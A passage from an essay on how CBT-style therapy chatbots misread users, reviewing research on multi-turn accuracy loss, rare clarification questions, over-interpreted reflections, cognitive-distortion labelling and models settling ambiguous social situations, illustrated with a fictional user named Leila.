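Only the user knows what "maybe" meant, so it is hard to prove that a chatbot misread it. Researchers can study the same tendency more easily in tasks with answers they can score. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and school mathematics, into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later reveals how many snowballs he makes in an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

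In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39% lower when they received an instruction piece by piece than when they received it whole. When they received all the pieces together as a list, they scored about 95% as well as with the whole instruction, so the loss came mainly from receiving the information gradually.

On the programming and mathematics tasks, models scored worst when they answered early. Conversations in which the model made its first attempt during the first fifth of the exchange averaged 30.9 out of 100, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This does not prove that answering early caused the lower scores, because the models chose when to answer and may have done so sooner on certain problems. The answers themselves give more direct evidence that it did. In most of the tasks where the researchers measured length, answers grew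 longer with each attempt, and the models kept relying on their earlier attempts instead of dropping assumptions that new information had made outdated.

A CBT chatbot could make the same mistake with a feeling or a motive. If it takes Leila's "fine" to mean that the missed greeting didn't bother her, it may keep assuming so even after she mentions feeling sick. A chatbot might also neglect what a user said in the middle of a conversation. In a summarising task where the simulated user supplied new documents at every turn, by the eighth turn 20% of the models' citations went to the latest documents, compared with 8% for those from the second or third turn. A chatbot with this tendency might miss that Leila's "she always ignores me" conflicts with something she said several messages before.

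The 39% figure is not an estimate of how often therapy chatbots misread people. The simulated user always supplied the missing facts and never became bored or offended, so the experiment did not test how models handle reluctance. A mathematics problem also has a definite missing piece, such as the number of snowballs, but when Leila writes "I guess", she may not know yet what she believes, and the chatbot's question may help her work it out.

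Newer models lose less accuracy, but the loss has not disappeared. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average drop of 33% when the six tasks were repeated, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *Found in Conversation* (2026) measured a drop of at least 31% in its baseline models before training them to handle instructions that arrive in pieces. The training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss, although the smallest model became worse at answering complete instructions. The weakness therefore seems to depend partly on training, and developers can reduce it.

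Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, ran a similar test on factual questions that require several steps. Across ten models, performance fell by 17% when the question arrived in pieces and the models had to answer from memory. They also tested systems that search a collection of documents before each reply. Performance fell by 11.7% when the search used everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. The questions were about people and films, but the difference is relevant to a chatbot that splits its work among components, because a component that receives only "I guess" lacks the earlier messages needed to interpret it.

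Repeating the user's earlier words can help a little. Laban and Hayashi had the simulated user restate all the previous pieces of the instruction at every turn, which raised GPT-4o's score on four tasks from 59.1 to 65.3. The model scored 93.0 when it was given the complete instruction. Repeating the earlier information was evidently not enough to stop the model from building on its first guess.

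### How often models ask for clarification

A model could avoid many early assumptions by asking a question. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether ten models ask for clarification when a question has several possible meanings, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Of the 1,000 questions used, 575 were ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised more than half of the ambiguous ones, often between 60% and 80%. When the models were given the questions without that instruction, nearly every response contained an answer. The models that asked for clarification most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

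Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages made the questions look answerable, and that training had rewarded useful answers more than admissions of doubt. A CBT chatbot can also draw on everything the user has written. If the same effect occurs in therapy, a long conversation could make the chatbot more likely to interpret "I guess" without asking, even when nothing in the conversation shows what the user meant.

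GPT-4, the model behind CRBot, was unusually poor at noticing ambiguity, recognising only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions, depending on whether it had the passages. This fits the reviewers' complaint about "maybe", though a question about a film is very different from a hedge in therapy. The other models often made the opposite error and called clear questions ambiguous. If a developer added a component that queried every reply it judged ambiguous, users might have to explain many answers that were already clear.

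The models in that study were old by 2026. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested newer ones on simulated office work, with important details missing from the instructions. Each model completed 100 sessions and had a tool for asking the user questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work.

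Newer models have since replaced these three as well, but the differences between them show that developers of a CBT chatbot cannot assume its model will ask when it should. Replacing the model could also change how often it asks. Asking often would not be enough either. The missing detail in an office task is usually a fact, such as a date or a file name, but a therapy chatbot also has to judge whether the user wants another question.

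### Answering "I guess"

Suppose Leila has not reached a balanced thought on her own, and the chatbot suggests one: "My manager was on the phone, so she may not have noticed me." Leila replies, "I guess."

She may agree and have nothing to add. She may accept this explanation for the missed greeting but still worry because the manager has not mentioned the report since Monday. She may find the thought reasonable but feel no better. Or she may think it is wrong but not want to argue. The chatbot has at least five ways to respond.

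| Choice | Possible wording | When it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | "How much do you believe that, from 0 to 10?" | She partly agrees | It is one more question, and a number does not explain the doubt |
| Offer options | "Does that fit, partly fit, or not really fit?" | She has trouble finding words | She may pick whichever answer ends the exercise soonest |
| Name the doubt | "You don't sound sure about that." | She is being polite | If she did agree, the chatbot has misread her |
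| Pause | "We can leave this here and come back to it." | She is tired or upset | The thought stays half tested, and she may feel dismissed |
| Go on | "How do you feel about this morning now?" | She agrees | If she doubts the thought, the next steps depend on something she does not believe |

If Leila agrees, continuing is the best choice, because any other response delays her. Let *d* be the chance that she doubts the thought, *h* the harm of continuing if she does, and *q* the harm of asking a question. The chatbot should ask first when *d* × *h* is greater than *q*. If continuing despite her doubts does ten times as much harm as asking, the chatbot should ask whenever the chance of doubt is above 10%. The chance is well above that if the CRBot reviewer is right that such hedges are usually closer to "no".

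The calculation is simplified because it assumes that the question will reveal the doubt and that every question burdens the user equally. In practice, each consecutive question is likely to be more of a burden than the last. Chan and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a fault made Tessa ask a user five more times whether she was enrolled in the study, and she never came back. Another user wrote about "hurting myself" with negative talk. Tessa treated this as a possible sign of suicide risk, asked about it and then got stuck in a loop. The user wrote, "I broke the bot", and left for good. These technical failures, in which the chatbot ignored clear answers, show how irritating it is to be asked a question again after answering it. They aren't evidence that one sensible follow-up question drives people away. CaiTI risked irritating users in the same way each time it rejected a valid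 answer.

Stopping too soon is also a problem. Some students in the study by Kian and colleagues complained that the chatbot cut them off at the end. A chatbot that treated every "I guess" as a wish to stop would frustrate people who wanted help saying more.

When someone who has been writing freely replies with a single "I guess", asking for the rating is probably the best first step. It takes one keystroke to answer and does not suggest what the doubt might be. If Leila writes "4", the chatbot can ask why the number isn't higher. She might then say that the phone call explains the greeting but not the silence about her report, a doubt that "I guess" left out and that she needs to examine next.

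If she answers "dunno", a third open question is unlikely to get a fuller answer. The chatbot could offer the short list of options and tell her she can leave the thought for now. Offering options also fits Young and Beck's advice that therapists may suggest several possibilities once other methods have failed.

The chatbot should respond differently if "I guess" comes after "yeah", "idk" and "sure". Another question about the manager would repeat CRBot's mistake of pressing on. The chatbot could instead say that Leila's answers have become shorter and ask whether she wants to continue, try something else or stop. This describes something she can see on the screen and leaves her to say why it happened. "You seem to be getting frustrated with me" might be true, but it would be a guess about her feelings.

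## Reflecting the user's feelings and thoughts without adding to them

A chatbot can misread a user's feelings even when the user has answered clearly. In CaiTI's field study, 30 of the faulty empathic replies added interpretation to answers that were neither very short nor inconsistent. A chatbot can limit how much it adds, but every reflection involves some interpretation because the chatbot has to choose what to repeat and how to word it. *Are Experts Needed?* (Wu, Balloccu and colleagues, 2023) even defines a reflection as the therapist's interpretation of what the client said.

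### From repeating to interpreting

Counsellors who use motivational interviewing, the method behind CaiTI's empathic replies, distinguish simple reflections, which stay close to the client's words, from complex ones. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) says a complex reflection adds "substantial meaning or emphasis". The paper includes instructions for a language model to write complex reflections by guessing what the client means, and the instructions mention nine types. An amplified reflection, for example, deliberately overstates or understates the client's words so that the client can correct it. A double-sided reflection gives both sides of a client's mixed feelings about a change, with more emphasis on the reasons for changing.

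Cognitive restructuring leaves less room for such additions, because the user goes on to test whatever thought the conversation has identified.

Suppose Leila writes that her manager normally says hello but didn't that morning, then adds, "I felt a bit sick when she walked past my desk." The table shows five possible reflections, each adding more to what Leila said than the one before.

| Possible reflection | What it adds | Support |
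|---|---|---|
| "You felt a bit sick when she walked past." | Nothing | Leila's own sentence |
| "You felt a bit sick when she walked past without saying hello." | The missing greeting | Leila mentioned it earlier |
| "You felt anxious when she walked past without saying hello." | An emotion | Weak, because shame, anger or a stomach upset can also make someone feel sick |
| "You felt anxious because she was ignoring you." | A cause, and a motive for the manager | None, because Leila wrote "when" and the manager may not have seen her |
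| "You felt anxious because being ignored makes you feel worthless." | A belief about herself | None, because Leila has said nothing about her worth |

The first two are simple reflections and the other three are complex. The last one contains three guesses: that Leila was anxious, that being ignored caused her anxiety, and that being ignored makes her feel worthless. If each guess independently had a 70% chance of being right, all three would be right only 34% of the time. Leila might also agree because the first guess is correct, without noticing that she has accepted the other two.

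### How much models add

Language models seem biased towards complex reflections. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, recorded 34 motivational interviewing sessions between a psychiatrist and patients at an addiction clinic in Bengaluru. They then had three models from 2025 write their own replies to the patients' recorded words. Each model was given the psychiatrist's earlier replies instead of its own.

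Complex reflections, which add meaning to what the person said, made up 39% of the psychiatrist's reflections and at least 96% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B and Grok 3. The models' median reply lengths ranged from 27 to 46 words, compared with 7 for the psychiatrist. The scoring scheme treats 40% complex reflections as fair and 50% as good, so the models gained marks for adding meaning. Gemini ranked first on 26 of the 34 transcripts.

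Jha and colleagues call the models' percentage unnaturally high and warn that the scoring method may partly explain the models' ranking. A therapist's "yeah" can be more helpful than a complex reflection, but the scoring gives it no credit. The researchers also contributed to the result by telling the models that reflections "should add something to the discussion". The result shows what models do when asked for this style, and they may add less under other instructions.

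In one session, a patient described finding their father drunk in the morning. The psychiatrist asked, "You didn't want to do that yourself?" The patient said no, and explained that they never smoked or drank before graduating and were "more into sports". The psychiatrist replied, "Okay." All three models wrote that the patient had made a conscious or intentional choice, and two described it as choosing a different path from the father's. The patient's "no" partly supports this, but a student busy with sport may never have made a decision about drinking. The scoring scheme counts how often a reply adds meaning. Because the patients' words were fixed, nobody could find out whether this patient would have agreed.

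### Five kinds of over-interpretation

A chatbot can over-interpret by changing the emotion a user names. Wang and colleagues describe a user who told CRBot about feeling "embarrassed", which CRBot summed up as "tough". One of the professionals who reviewed the transcripts objected that "embarrassment is just that—embarrassment". "Tough" is sympathetic and no stronger than "embarrassed", but it could describe almost any bad experience. People usually feel embarrassed about how others see them, so CRBot could have followed up on the user's own word by asking, for example, what they feared other people had noticed.

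A chatbot can also assume the cause of a user's feelings. Another user felt stressed about not having completed enough work, and CRBot assumed, without asking, that dissatisfaction with their progress was the only source of the stress. A reviewer pointed out that the user might be nervous because the work was not done, or because they believed that their work was never enough. A plan might solve the practical problem of unfinished work, while cognitive restructuring could test the belief.

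Newer models make assumptions of this kind too. In an example from *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3 explained a user's distress in its first reply by saying "It just means you've learned to protect others". Given the same message, Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, asked what made the user feel certain. The researchers chose this comparison as an illustration, so it does not show how often either system makes such assumptions.

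Chatbots sometimes invent a link between two things that the user said separately. This was the most common fault in CaiTI's guidance during the CBT exercise. Gemma did the same in a reply to the patient with the drunk father. The patient had said that their mother was abroad at the time and, later, that they had to put their father to bed. Gemma replied that the scene must have been unsettling, "especially knowing your mother was away and you felt solely responsible". In the part of the session that Jha and colleagues print, the patient never mentions feeling solely responsible. Links like this are hard to notice because most of the sentence is accurate.

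Sometimes the chatbot identifies the feeling correctly but treats it as a mistake. CRBot challenged anger that one of its reviewers considered a natural response to someone's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suggest that it did this because it was designed to prioritise finding and correcting negative feelings. Anger can be a sign that people need to set a boundary, and CBT does not require them to argue themselves out of it. If Leila's manager had insulted her in front of the team, asking for evidence against her anger would imply that she was wrong to feel it.

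As with the misread "maybe", the study does not report how often these errors occur. The user who felt embarrassed might have accepted "tough" as a fair summary, but the chatbot had no reason to replace the user's own word.

The fifth kind is to read an ordinary difficulty as a symptom. If Leila says she slept badly the night before handing in her report, a chatbot might tell her this sounds like an anxiety disorder, though one bad night before a deadline is weak evidence of one.

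### Everyday troubles read as illness

In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) found this last error in the reasoning that models write before they answer. The researchers, who work for the online therapy company BetterHelp, gave eight models short descriptions of fictional people. Seven kinds of description matched a mental health condition. The eighth, a control, described someone with only everyday troubles, who sometimes felt worried or a little sad, or slept badly.

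For each person, the models wrote out their reasoning and then answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether they would be willing to have the person marry into the family. In the main test, they were instructed to act as an expert therapist. Two clinical psychologists had drawn up categories of stigmatising reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.5 used these to tag what each model wrote.

Most models received many tags for their answers about the person with everyday troubles, usually for treating normal behaviour as a sign of mental illness. Each model answered 42 questions about this kind of person, and one answer could receive several tags. Claude Opus 4.5 received 18 tags, and the others received 40 to 58. One model said it was "probably willing" to accept the person into the family, but its reasoning called this a "cautious willingness" given the person's emotional struggles.

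The models still made this error, but less often, when the instructions told them to answer as an everyday person. Sankar and colleagues suggest that a model playing a therapist takes on the diagnostic part of the role but not other skills, such as recognising the normal ups and downs of life. Developers often give CBT chatbots the same role. CRBot's instructions, for example, included "You are a cognitive behavior therapist".

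These figures are not error rates for conversations. The models were reasoning about a stranger to answer a survey, and one question asked how likely the person was to have a mental illness, which encourages them to look for symptoms. A chatbot might also reason this way without telling the user. The low count for Claude Opus 4.5 is also less certain because the same model did the tagging. Its tags closely matched human annotation on 100 test examples, but it may still have been more lenient towards reasoning like its own.

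### Extracting thoughts and emotions from text

A chatbot that leads a user through a thought record has to separate the user's thoughts from feelings and events. Sinha and colleagues did this in a separate step, using GPT-4o mini to divide each message into triggers, automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviours before another model replied. From one message it extracted the thought "I'm a burden on other people", the emotions shame and sadness, and the behaviours of keeping things to oneself and putting on a smile. It left the trigger blank because the user had not mentioned a particular event. Leaving a field blank is the right response to missing information, and the chatbot can then ask the user for it.

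The researchers do not report how often these extractions were accurate. They evaluated the replies instead, using 14 cases based on role-played CBT sessions, with GPT-4o mini also simulating the user. At every turn, three small models each wrote three candidate replies: a validating reflection, a Socratic question and an alternative perspective. The model then selected one as the best.

Eight reviewers, including psychology students, academics and people from industry, judged those choices in one transcript per model. They preferred the model's own choice 57.5% of the time for Gemma 3, 47.5% for GPT-OSS and 22.2% for Mistral. But they agreed with one another little more often than would be expected by chance. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is complete, ranged from 0.02 to 0.12.

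The reviewers also rated how strongly each approach appeared in the replies. Their agreement was again low for validation and reflection, between −0.01 and 0.20 on a similar scale, compared with between 0.10 and 0.43 for Socratic questioning. Questions are fairly easy to recognise, but the reviewers evidently had different ideas of what makes a good reflection.

Recognising emotions seems to be easier. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) compared a model's ratings of nine client emotions with those of trained psychology students. Agreement averaged 0.743, where 1 is perfect. It was highest for disgust, enjoyment and anger, at about 0.80, and lowest for fear (0.706), surprise (0.677) and depression (0.659).

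The weakest results are a concern for CBT chatbots because their users often come with fear or low mood. The researchers attribute these results to the difficulty of inferring complex emotions from text alone. The scores show that the model read the text much as the students did. They are weaker evidence that it read the clients correctly, because the students were not clinicians and, like the model, could not ask the clients what they felt.

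### Labelling distortions

Some chatbots also tell users which cognitive distortion a thought contains. Four studies have tested how well models do this.

For *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?* (Hodson and Williamson, 2024), two therapists wrote thoughts that each illustrated one distortion. *CBT-BENCH* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used posts from online forums, which experts had edited so that each stated a situation and the writer's thoughts. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) used a larger collection of messages in the writers' own words. *Multi-View Attention Multiple-Instance Learning Enhanced by LLM Reasoning for Cognitive Distortion Detection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used mainly Korean adolescents' requests for advice.

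| Study | Texts | Agreement among people | Results for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodson and Williamson, tested in June 2023 | 20 thoughts | Kappa of 0.44 between two therapists labelling model-written examples | ChatGPT-4 identified 15 of 20, and Google's Bard 10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 146 edited posts | Two new experts scored 49 out of 100 against the existing expert labels | Six models scored 40 to 45 |
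| Sharma and colleagues | 2,530 messages | The two original annotators agreed on 33.7% of the messages they both labelled | GPT-4 agreed with itself across five runs, with a kappa of up to 0.78 |
| Kim and colleagues | 5,000 Korean texts | Pairs of psychologists confirmed the existing label for 4,510 | Three models together proposed an average of 11.6 distortions per text |

The scores, out of 100, combine the share of assigned labels that were correct with the share of correct labels that were found. The models came within nine points of the experts, but the experts' score was also low. Lack of CBT knowledge does not explain this, since GPT-4o scored 94% on multiple-choice questions about CBT and the experts scored 91%. Larger models were no better at labelling, and the best model score came from one of the smallest, Mistral 7B.

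Zhang and colleagues found that models sometimes applied a label when the text met only part of its definition. Personalisation, for example, means blaming oneself for something outside one's control, but Llama 3.1 405B applied the label to a text whose writer blamed someone else. A chatbot that made this mistake with Leila would have her examine self-blame when she was blaming her manager.

GPT-4's consistency does not guarantee that its labels are right. In one message, a mother wrote that her five-year-old daughter had heard voices at school. GPT-4 labelled the message as personalisation in all five runs of one test, while GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its five. Across the whole collection, at the same settings, GPT-4 found emotional reasoning (treating a feeling as proof of a fact) in 38% of the messages, and GPT-4o found it in 12%. The label a user receives may therefore depend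 on which model the developer has chosen.

Sharma and colleagues asked three psychology experts to judge 101 messages that GPT-4 and the original annotators had labelled differently. The experts chose GPT-4's labels and the annotators' labels almost equally often, but their agreement with one another was low (kappa = 0.20). One expert rejected both labels for 45% of the messages, while the other two did so for 5% and 9%.

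One message that divided the experts came from a woman in a violent marriage who kept hearing that she was good for nothing. The original label was overgeneralisation, and GPT-4 chose emotional reasoning and all-or-nothing thinking. In the excerpt the researchers print, she describes what other people did and said to her and says she could no longer tolerate it. The excerpt contains no clear thought of her own that could be distorted. People and models both seem to have treated her distress as evidence of faulty thinking, much as CRBot treated justified anger.

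The researchers noticed that many of the messages described events and feelings without stating a thought. They point out that a therapist would normally ask about the thought before naming a distortion. But missing thoughts explain only part of the disagreement, because the posts in the *CBT-BENCH* test did state them and experts still scored only 49. The categories also overlap. If Leila wrote "she'll get rid of me over this", one therapist could reasonably call it fortune-telling and another could reasonably call it catastrophising.

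The average of 11.6 distortions per text partly reflects the task, so it may overstate how much the models over-interpret. Kim and colleagues asked three models to suggest several distortions each, and many of the suggestions probably overlapped. The figure still shows how many readings a model can produce when a developer asks for them. The psychologists in this study also agreed far more often than the annotators in the English one, but they were checking existing labels, and accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one independently. If users respond in the same way, their agreement with a chatbot's label is weak evidence that it fits.

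Low agreement limits what reviewers can call an error. If a chatbot labels Leila's thought catastrophising and a reviewer prefers fortune-telling, the chatbot has not clearly misread her. Reviewers can be more confident when they judge a statement that the chatbot attributes to the user, because they can search the transcript for it. If the chatbot summarises "embarrassed" as "tough", they may disagree about whether the summary was harmful, but they can all see which word the user wrote.

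### When adding meaning helps

Therapists also add meaning to what patients say, and a chatbot that never did so would miss a lot. Later in the session with the drunk father, the patient said of learning that their mother was dying, "That's where everything started." The psychiatrist replied, "You had a very strong connection with your mother." The patient answered, "Yes. She was my god."

The psychiatrist's sentence was a complex reflection, since the patient had just been talking about events, not the relationship. It was short and made only one claim, so the patient could easily have rejected it. Instead, the patient described the bond in stronger words than the psychiatrist had used. That is better evidence that the reflection was accurate than a bare "yes", because someone who was only being polite would have had less reason to do so.

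In an exercise from *CBT-BENCH*, a human and a model both turned a client's frustration into disappointment. The client had gone to a social event, as planned, but managed to say hello to only one person. Llama 3.1 405B replied that the client sounded disappointed with themselves for not meeting their own expectations, which added a reason for the feeling. It then asked an open question about what had held the client back, suggesting anxiety, fear of rejection "or something else". The human reply, from a CBT training book, presented disappointment as a possibility, saying that the client "might be a bit disappointed", and then gave the therapist's own view that the client had made significant progress.

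A simple reflection lets the client correct the facts before the chatbot relies on them. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (2025) credits GPT-4's complex reflections with helping to explore clients' problems more deeply, but warns that a model that uses too few simple reflections may miss important details of a client's work or personal life.

Ratings by outside readers are of limited help in deciding when an interpretation is useful. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Reflect?*, Basar, Sun and colleagues (2025) conclude that models can write reflections comparable to those of human therapists, but they still found significant problems when they analysed the content. A project summary, *Large-scale human evaluation on LLM-generated "Reflections" in motivational interviewing (MI)* (2024), lists the judges' four criteria: appropriateness,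 relevance, engagement and naturalness. A reflection can seem relevant and natural to a reader and still attribute to the client a feeling they did not have.

Experts can't rely on style to spot such additions either. In a separate test by Jha and colleagues, two psychiatrists tried to tell model-written therapist replies from human ones. They were right 56% of the time, less than the 67% they would have scored by always answering "AI".

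To measure how accurate interpretations are, researchers would have to ask clients, preferably in a way that made it easy to say no. The tests of reflections described here used fixed transcripts, simulated users or outside judges. They show that models add a lot and that readers often like the result, but not how often the additions are true. The argument for occasional interpretation therefore rests mainly on clinical practice, including Young and Beck's advice to respond to hints and let the patient correct the therapist's summary.

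A chatbot has the best grounds for an interpretation when several of the user's statements support it. Suppose Leila says that she felt sick when her manager walked past, has checked her email every few minutes since Monday, and has reread the report four times. The chatbot could reasonably ask, "Have you been worried about what your manager thought of the report?", even though Leila has not used the word "worried". If she says yes, the chatbot has helped her name the feeling. If she answers, "No, I found a mistake in it and I haven't told her", the chatbot has learned something her earlier statements didn't reveal, and the exercise can turn to the mistake.

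## Explaining what other people meant

A chatbot can also mind-read people who aren't in the conversation. Leila can correct a wrong guess about her own feelings, but if the chatbot tells her that a friend is angry, or just busy, she may not know whether it's right. The chatbot knows the friend only through what she has typed.

### A friend who has not replied

South Gloucestershire Council's *Dealing with negative thoughts* (2019), a web page for young people, works through a common case in which someone messages a friend, hears nothing for a day and thinks, "I must have done something to upset them." The only evidence for this is the silence, but the friend might be busy or have a broken phone, and the person can't think of anything they did wrong. The balanced thought begins "I don't know why they haven't replied" and ends with a plan to call.

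The person has listed other explanations, looked for evidence and accepted not knowing. "They might be busy" is also a guess, but it is useful because it shows that the silence has several possible causes. Like the NHS, the council also suggests asking what you would say to a friend who had this thought. The council's sample answer, "I'm sure you haven't upset them", goes further than the evidence, and the balanced thought leaves that reassurance out. Calling makes sense whether the friend is upset, busy or ill.

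Suppose Leila brings this problem to a chatbot and it replies, "She's probably just swamped at work." The reply is kind and plausible, but it replaces one unsupported explanation with another. If her friend posts holiday photos that evening, the chatbot's explanation will look wrong and Leila's own may seem more convincing. Leila also hasn't practised leaving the question open, so she may need to ask again the next time someone is slow to reply.

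Repeated asking is especially concerning in obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD). In exposure therapy, patients face what they fear without checking or seeking reassurance, and learn that what they dread does not happen. In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue that an answer that ends the uncertainty too early may weaken this learning. Relatives eventually tire of answering the same question, but a chatbot can answer it indefinitely. Nobody has tested whether reassurance from AI has this effect, and the theory fits OCD better than everyday worry about a friend.

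### How models settle an ambiguous situation

In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to situations like Leila's. They wrote 24 short prompts, six for each of four kinds of relationship: early romance, teacher and student, workplace hierarchy, and ambiguous friendship. Every situation had several plausible interpretations, and nobody could verify the other person's intention at the time. In March 2025 they gave each prompt once to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, which produced 72 replies. Newer models have since replaced all three.

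The researchers counted only 9 replies (12.5%) that left the situation open. To qualify, a reply had to acknowledge the uncertainty, avoid settling on one interpretation and give no advice that assumed one. The table shows the ways the other replies reached a conclusion, with invented examples about Leila's friend. A reply could do so in more than one way.

| What the model did | Replies out of 72 | Possible reply to Leila |
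|---|---|---|
| Developed the user's own interpretation | 20 | "A whole day of silence does suggest she's upset." |
| Replaced it with an equally definite one | 9 | "You're reading too much into this. She's busy." |
| Gave advice that assumed one interpretation | 63 | "Apologise, then give her some space." |
| Hedged but still favoured one conclusion | 63 | "It's hard to know, but she may need some distance." |

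One prompt described a woman who laughed all evening but said goodbye without mentioning another meeting. Gemini treated the laughter as decisive and replied that there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again". In another prompt, a student feared that a teacher didn't think highly of them, and Claude answered that the student was "probably reading too much into it". Claude's reply resembles a balanced thought, but the student did not work it out themselves and had no better evidence for it than for the fear.

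Hedged wording that supports a single conclusion is the hardest of these to spot. Claude used it in 22 of its 24 replies. An evaluator who searched for words such as "maybe" would have rated those replies as cautious, even though they would have given a user only one explanation.

Models also developed the user's interpretation more often in replies to first-person accounts (13 of 36) than when the user described another person's situation (7 of 36). They replaced it less often in the first-person versions, in 3 replies compared with 6. These numbers are small, but people using a CBT chatbot nearly always write about themselves, so for them the chatbot agreeing with the feared explanation may be a greater risk than replacing it.

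The published counts also conflict. Gemini gave advice that assumed an interpretation in all 24 of its replies and GPT-4o in 23, while Claude hedged towards one conclusion in 22. At least 69 of the 72 replies therefore favoured one interpretation, which leaves at most 3 that kept the question open, not 9 (12.5%). The models rarely preserved uncertainty by either count, but the 12.5% figure is unreliable.

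The advice category is debatable too. Gemini suggested "a direct, but gentle, conversation" with a friend who had not repaid a debt. Yuan and colleagues counted this as settling why the friend had not paid, because it treated the debt as an awkwardness the two could put right. A CBT therapist might suggest the same conversation as a way to find out why, much as the council suggests a call. One researcher did all the coding, so nobody knows how many of the 63 replies a second person would have classified the same way. The models were also instructed to help someone "interpret" the situation, which invited them to offer an interpretation.

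### Asking the same question four times

People who worry about a friend's silence often return to it. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a user keeps asking without adding facts. Their test, MentalLoom, contains 604 short stories in which someone behaves ambiguously towards the narrator. In one, Alex hands the narrator two concert tickets, asks "Do you want to come with me on Saturday?", smiles briefly and goes back to his phone.

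Eight models with freely downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, received each story in three versions. One version said nothing about the narrator's mental health, one opened with symptoms of depression, and one opened with symptoms of social anxiety. The scripted user first asked for a numbered list of as many plausible explanations for the behaviour as the model could give. The next three messages each asked the model what it thought explained the behaviour. The user said in the first that they were replaying the event, in the second that they still felt unsettled, and in the third that they needed "a clear answer" to stop thinking about it.

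Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled every explanation in the replies. The researchers combined two of its labels into a certainty-weighted score. The first, *v*, is +1 if the explanation is favourable or reassuring towards the user, −1 if it implies rejection or hostility, and 0 otherwise. The second, *c*, is 1/3 for an explanation presented as possible, 2/3 for one presented as likely or preferred, and 1 for one stated with high certainty. The score is the average of *v* × *c* over all the explanations in a reply.

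Suppose a chatbot gives Leila three explanations for her friend's silence:

| Explanation | *v* | *c* | *v* × *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She may be annoyed with you." | −1 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| "She may feel overwhelmed." | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| "She probably wants to send you a proper answer." | +1 | 2/3 | +2/3 |

The products add up to 1/3, and dividing by the three explanations gives a score of 1/9, or about +11%. If the next reply repeats only the third explanation, the score rises to +67%, although the chatbot words it no more confidently. The score can therefore rise either because the chatbot words kind explanations more confidently or because it drops the unkind and neutral ones.

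The average score rose between the first and last turns in all three versions:

| Version | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | +3.8% | +16.4% | +9.7% | +17.7% |
| Depression | +4.9% | +17.8% | +16.5% | +20.0% |
| Social anxiety | +5.2% | +20.0% | +20.4% | +23.4% |

Between 81% and 91% of each rise came at the second turn, when the user stopped asking for a list and began asking what the model thought. After that, the user grew more distressed but kept asking the same question, and the scores rose by only 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points. Much of the overall rise therefore probably reflects the change of question.

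Fong and colleagues also sent the final request without the earlier turns. The models expressed more certainty, and were more favourable towards the user, when the request came at the end of the conversation. This is better evidence that the conversation had an effect, because the request was worded identically in both cases.

In their first answers, models presented about 94% to 96% of their explanations as possibilities. They used high-certainty wording for 4.8% of explanations when the user disclosed no condition, 3.4% when the user disclosed depression and 3.1% when the user disclosed social anxiety. The high-certainty share still averaged about 5% at the last turn. The share presented as likely or preferred grew more, from 1–2% at the first turn to 29–34% at the last. It was even higher at the second turn, so the models did not become steadily more committed as the user kept asking.

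The models varied widely around these averages. In the last turn, DeepSeek-V3.1 stated 18% of its explanations with high certainty when the user disclosed nothing, 25% after a disclosure of depression and 27% after one of social anxiety. For six of the eight models, the share never exceeded 2.2% in that turn. A developer's choice of model could therefore matter more than how many times a user asks.

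When users disclosed depression, the share of negative explanations in the first answers rose from 30% to 39%. With social anxiety, it rose to 34%. Explanations favourable to the user also became more common, rising from 18% to about 21% in both cases. Both shares could rise because an explanation such as "she felt overwhelmed" counts as negative without being hostile to the user. The models probably attributed more troubles to the other person after a disclosure. Leila might find it comforting to hear that her friend is struggling, but the chatbot would have no more evidence for this than for the friend being angry.

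GLM-5.3-Flash labelled fewer than 1% of the explanations implausible on average, so checking whether an explanation sounds reasonable would catch almost none of these guesses. Its labels agreed well with those of two psychologists on a sample of 120 replies (kappa = 0.82). The stories may not resemble real life, because two language models wrote them, in English, and GLM-5.3-Flash filtered them. The users also followed a script regardless of the model's replies.

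### Conversations with real users

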